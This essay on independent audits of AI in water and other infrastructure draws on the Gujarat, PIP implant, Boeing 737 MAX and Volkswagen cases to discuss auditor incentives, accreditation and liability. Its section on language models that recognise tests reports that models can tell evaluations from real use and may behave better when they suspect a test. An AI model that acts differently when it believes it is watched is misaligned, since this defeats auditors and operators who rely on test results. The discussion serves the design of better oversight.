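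Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy, because two competent AI auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could still check the measurable parts of an audit by rerunning the hidden tests on the same model version or recounting missed contamination events in the same logs. It would not have to check every audit. If a firm falsified results at ten plants and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

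Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and all measured the same pollutants against numerical limits. AI auditors have no agreed limit on how many blockages a pump model may miss, and they would need one before anyone could reward them for accuracy.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and finance the system through industry fees. But the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report might stay out. A sector regulator could avoid this by charging every utility a small fee and assigning the auditors itself.

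### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the declared medical silicone. About 300,000 women received them. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to assess its quality system and design documents as its notified body. (TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo, is a separate company.) TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never examined the business records or had the implants tested. Invoices would probably have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

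EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. An auditor at the water works could similarly compare the vendor's account with records kept for other purposes, such as invoices for sensor repairs or the operator's change log.

The Boeing employees who assessed the 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could see much more, including engineering data inside the company. The FAA lets selected employees of an aircraft manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf, but the manufacturer continues to pay them. A congressional investigation later revealed that in a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

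The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the function much more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the function before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Access to the data was not enough, because the people who had it answered to Boeing and the officials who decided on training did not have it.

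The Boeing case is also relevant to auditors who work inside AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like privileges. These researchers, who work for evaluation organisations themselves, warn that this could normalise evaluation on the developers' terms, and they report disputes over what evaluators may publish. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Embedded evaluators would be more credible if they were paid by someone other than the company, moved to a different company every few years, and could report to a regulator without the company's permission.

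### How a company can distort the test

A company can offer the auditor its best system. Brundage and colleagues describe one version of this problem, "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A pump-monitoring vendor might likewise suggest auditing a new station with recently calibrated sensors. To avoid this, the auditor can ask for a list of every installation and pick sites at random.

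The company can also give the auditor a special version of its model. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, and it came second. The public version ranked about thirtieth when the site tested it. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, but many readers of the ranking would have assumed that they could download the same model. File hashes can reveal a special version if the auditor can compare the model tested with the one in service. Detecting answers that a developer has quietly substituted is much harder, as the experiment on audit access showed.

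Volkswagen went further and built cars that detected the official emissions test. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and steering wheel position, which hardly changes on rollers. The emissions controls worked fully when these signals matched the test, but did much less on the road. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had such software.

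In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen models and drove the cars on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Laboratory tests had missed these excess emissions for years. The researchers needed neither the source code nor Volkswagen's permission. After they published their results in 2014, US regulators investigated, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating on the laboratory tests.

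An auditor of infrastructure AI can do something similar by comparing test results with operating data. Suppose a pump model detects 95% of 300 simulated faults but only 24 of 40 real faults found in repair records. The rate for real faults is 60%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The vendor may have cheated, or simulated faults may be easier to detect. Either way, the auditor should report the 60% as better evidence of how the model performs in service.

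Surprise tests also help. In a plant, an auditor could agree with one senior manager on a month for the tests and choose the hours at random. The tests would still need protective limits, so that a simulated sensor failure could not stop a real pump.

### Language models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Models and people both did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent carrying out a task.

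That experiment measured whether the models could recognise a test, but not whether doing so changed their behaviour. Anthropic found some evidence that it can. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model's responses had mentioned suspecting a test in about 13% of the conversations from one automated audit. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Its good behaviour in the original tests may therefore have depended partly on recognising that they were tests. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at recognising a test.

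A small model that monitors pumps has no comparable ability, so the problem mainly concerns control-room assistants and agents. An assistant might follow every safety rule when a prompt begins "Test case 14: the chlorine sensor has failed", but take shortcuts on an ordinary night shift. Auditors can make tests more realistic if they take genuine requests from the operator's logs, change one important detail in each, and mix them with normal traffic. They can also ask the model to sort the tests from the genuine requests. If it succeeds much more often than chance, the tests aren't realistic enough. With white-box access, an auditor could repeat Anthropic's experiment and check whether the assistant becomes less careful.

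### Accreditation and assurance levels

Accreditation means a recognised body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. An auditor who meets the standard could correctly certify that a vendor reviews its test results every month, even though the vendor's contamination model misses a common solvent. The water works would therefore also need an assessment of the model and the plant.

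Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Accreditation can exclude people who lack the necessary skills, but it does little to counter pressure from clients unless the accrediting body also checks finished audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

US states have begun by accrediting and registering auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, SB 813, that lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require any AI company or operator to be evaluated. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois will require annual third-party audits from 2028, but only for large developers of advanced models and only for catastrophic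 risks, so none of these laws requires an audit of a pump model.

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, described earlier, indicate how much an auditor could have missed. A utility that receives a level 1 report on its control-room assistant should not assume that the auditor has ruled out deception like Volkswagen's in its emissions tests. The levels describe confidence in the findings, but they are easy to misread as safety ratings. An auditor could conclude at a high assurance level that a company's safeguards are very poor.

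Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They favour standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Desai adds that assessors should disclose commercial ties before work begins and submit to independent quality reviews. The White House accord leaves such terms undefined. Disclosure is easy to require, but Gujarat shows the risk of relying on it. Regulators, auditors and plants there all knew who paid for the audits and told the researchers that the resulting information was unreliable, yet the arrangement continued.

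### Liability and protection for people who report flaws

An auditor who may have to pay damages for a careless report has more reason to be thorough. Women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies then had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. French courts disagreed about the company's responsibility for years, until a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Such a slow process is a weak deterrent. Heavier liability could drive small auditors out of the market or lead them to write reports too narrow to be useful. A contract could require the auditor to carry insurance and could cap damages at the insured amount, except in cases of fraud.

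Some proposals would instead reduce the liability of the company that gets the audit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan, reflected in SB 813 at the time, to give companies some legal immunity if they could prove they were following safety standards. This would encourage companies to get certified, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If the certifier then missed a fault, the people harmed might have nobody to sue.

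Researchers who look for flaws without an invitation also face legal risks, because their tests may breach a supplier's terms or laws against hacking. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* notes that safe harbours, which legally protect people who meet set conditions, could cover independent researchers as well as AI companies. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for good-faith testing that follows established practice. According to *FLARE-AI*, outside researchers bring a wider range of expertise and can respond quickly to new problems.

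The West Virginia team could test Volkswagens because anyone could obtain and drive one. A researcher who rents access to a control-room assistant may not have that freedom. A safe harbour for infrastructure should protect tests on a downloaded model, a rented account or a replica, along with confidential reports to the vendor and operator. It should not protect experiments on a live water supply. Employees of plants and vendors also need protection, because they may know about a fault long before any auditor arrives.

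### The shortage of qualified auditors

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background covers every part of an AI audit. Auditing a waterworks also requires someone who knows that stopping a pump can draw dirty groundwater into the pipes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so there is no established profession from which to recruit people with all these skills.

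As a rough estimate, if 1,000 sites each required three auditors for four weeks a year, a national programme would need 12,000 weeks of work, or about 270 people working 45 weeks each. Many of the best candidates would come from vendors and utilities, so waiting periods meant to protect independence would reduce the number available.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations work in consortia or subcontract to specialists. For infrastructure, AI specialists could examine a supplier's model once for all the utilities that use it, while plant engineers tested each installation. The two groups would have to share their findings, because a limitation that seems minor in the model may matter a lot at a plant with only one chlorine sensor.

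### Do audits give false comfort?

Sceptics fear that audits will reassure people without making anything safer. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that badly designed assessments could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest, but says that even well-meant tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know.

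The think tank cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires bias audits of AI hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers initially decide whether theirs qualify. In a study published in 2024, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Infrastructure rules could fail in the same way if vendors decide for themselves whether their products are safety components.

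Companies may also ignore what auditors find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports on advanced AI models. It found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. But a utility using one of these models would have no way to tell which problems remained.

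Without an audit, people will still draw comfort from something else, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Under the EU's internal control procedure, a utility sees a CE mark, which looks just as reassuring as an audit but rests on the provider's own assessment. Gujarat's experience also suggests that governments can fix the causes of false comfort. Its old audit system produced little useful information, but within two years the reformed version had made auditors report more honestly and reduced pollution.

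That reply depends on someone acting on the results. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, but only one of the policy responses the Belfer Center documented was binding. At the water works, the contract could set a deadline for fixing each serious fault, require the auditor to retest, and require a report to the regulator if the fault remained. The operator should also keep its laboratory samples and fixed alarms after the model passes, because removing them after a weak audit could leave the water supply less safe than if there had been no audit.
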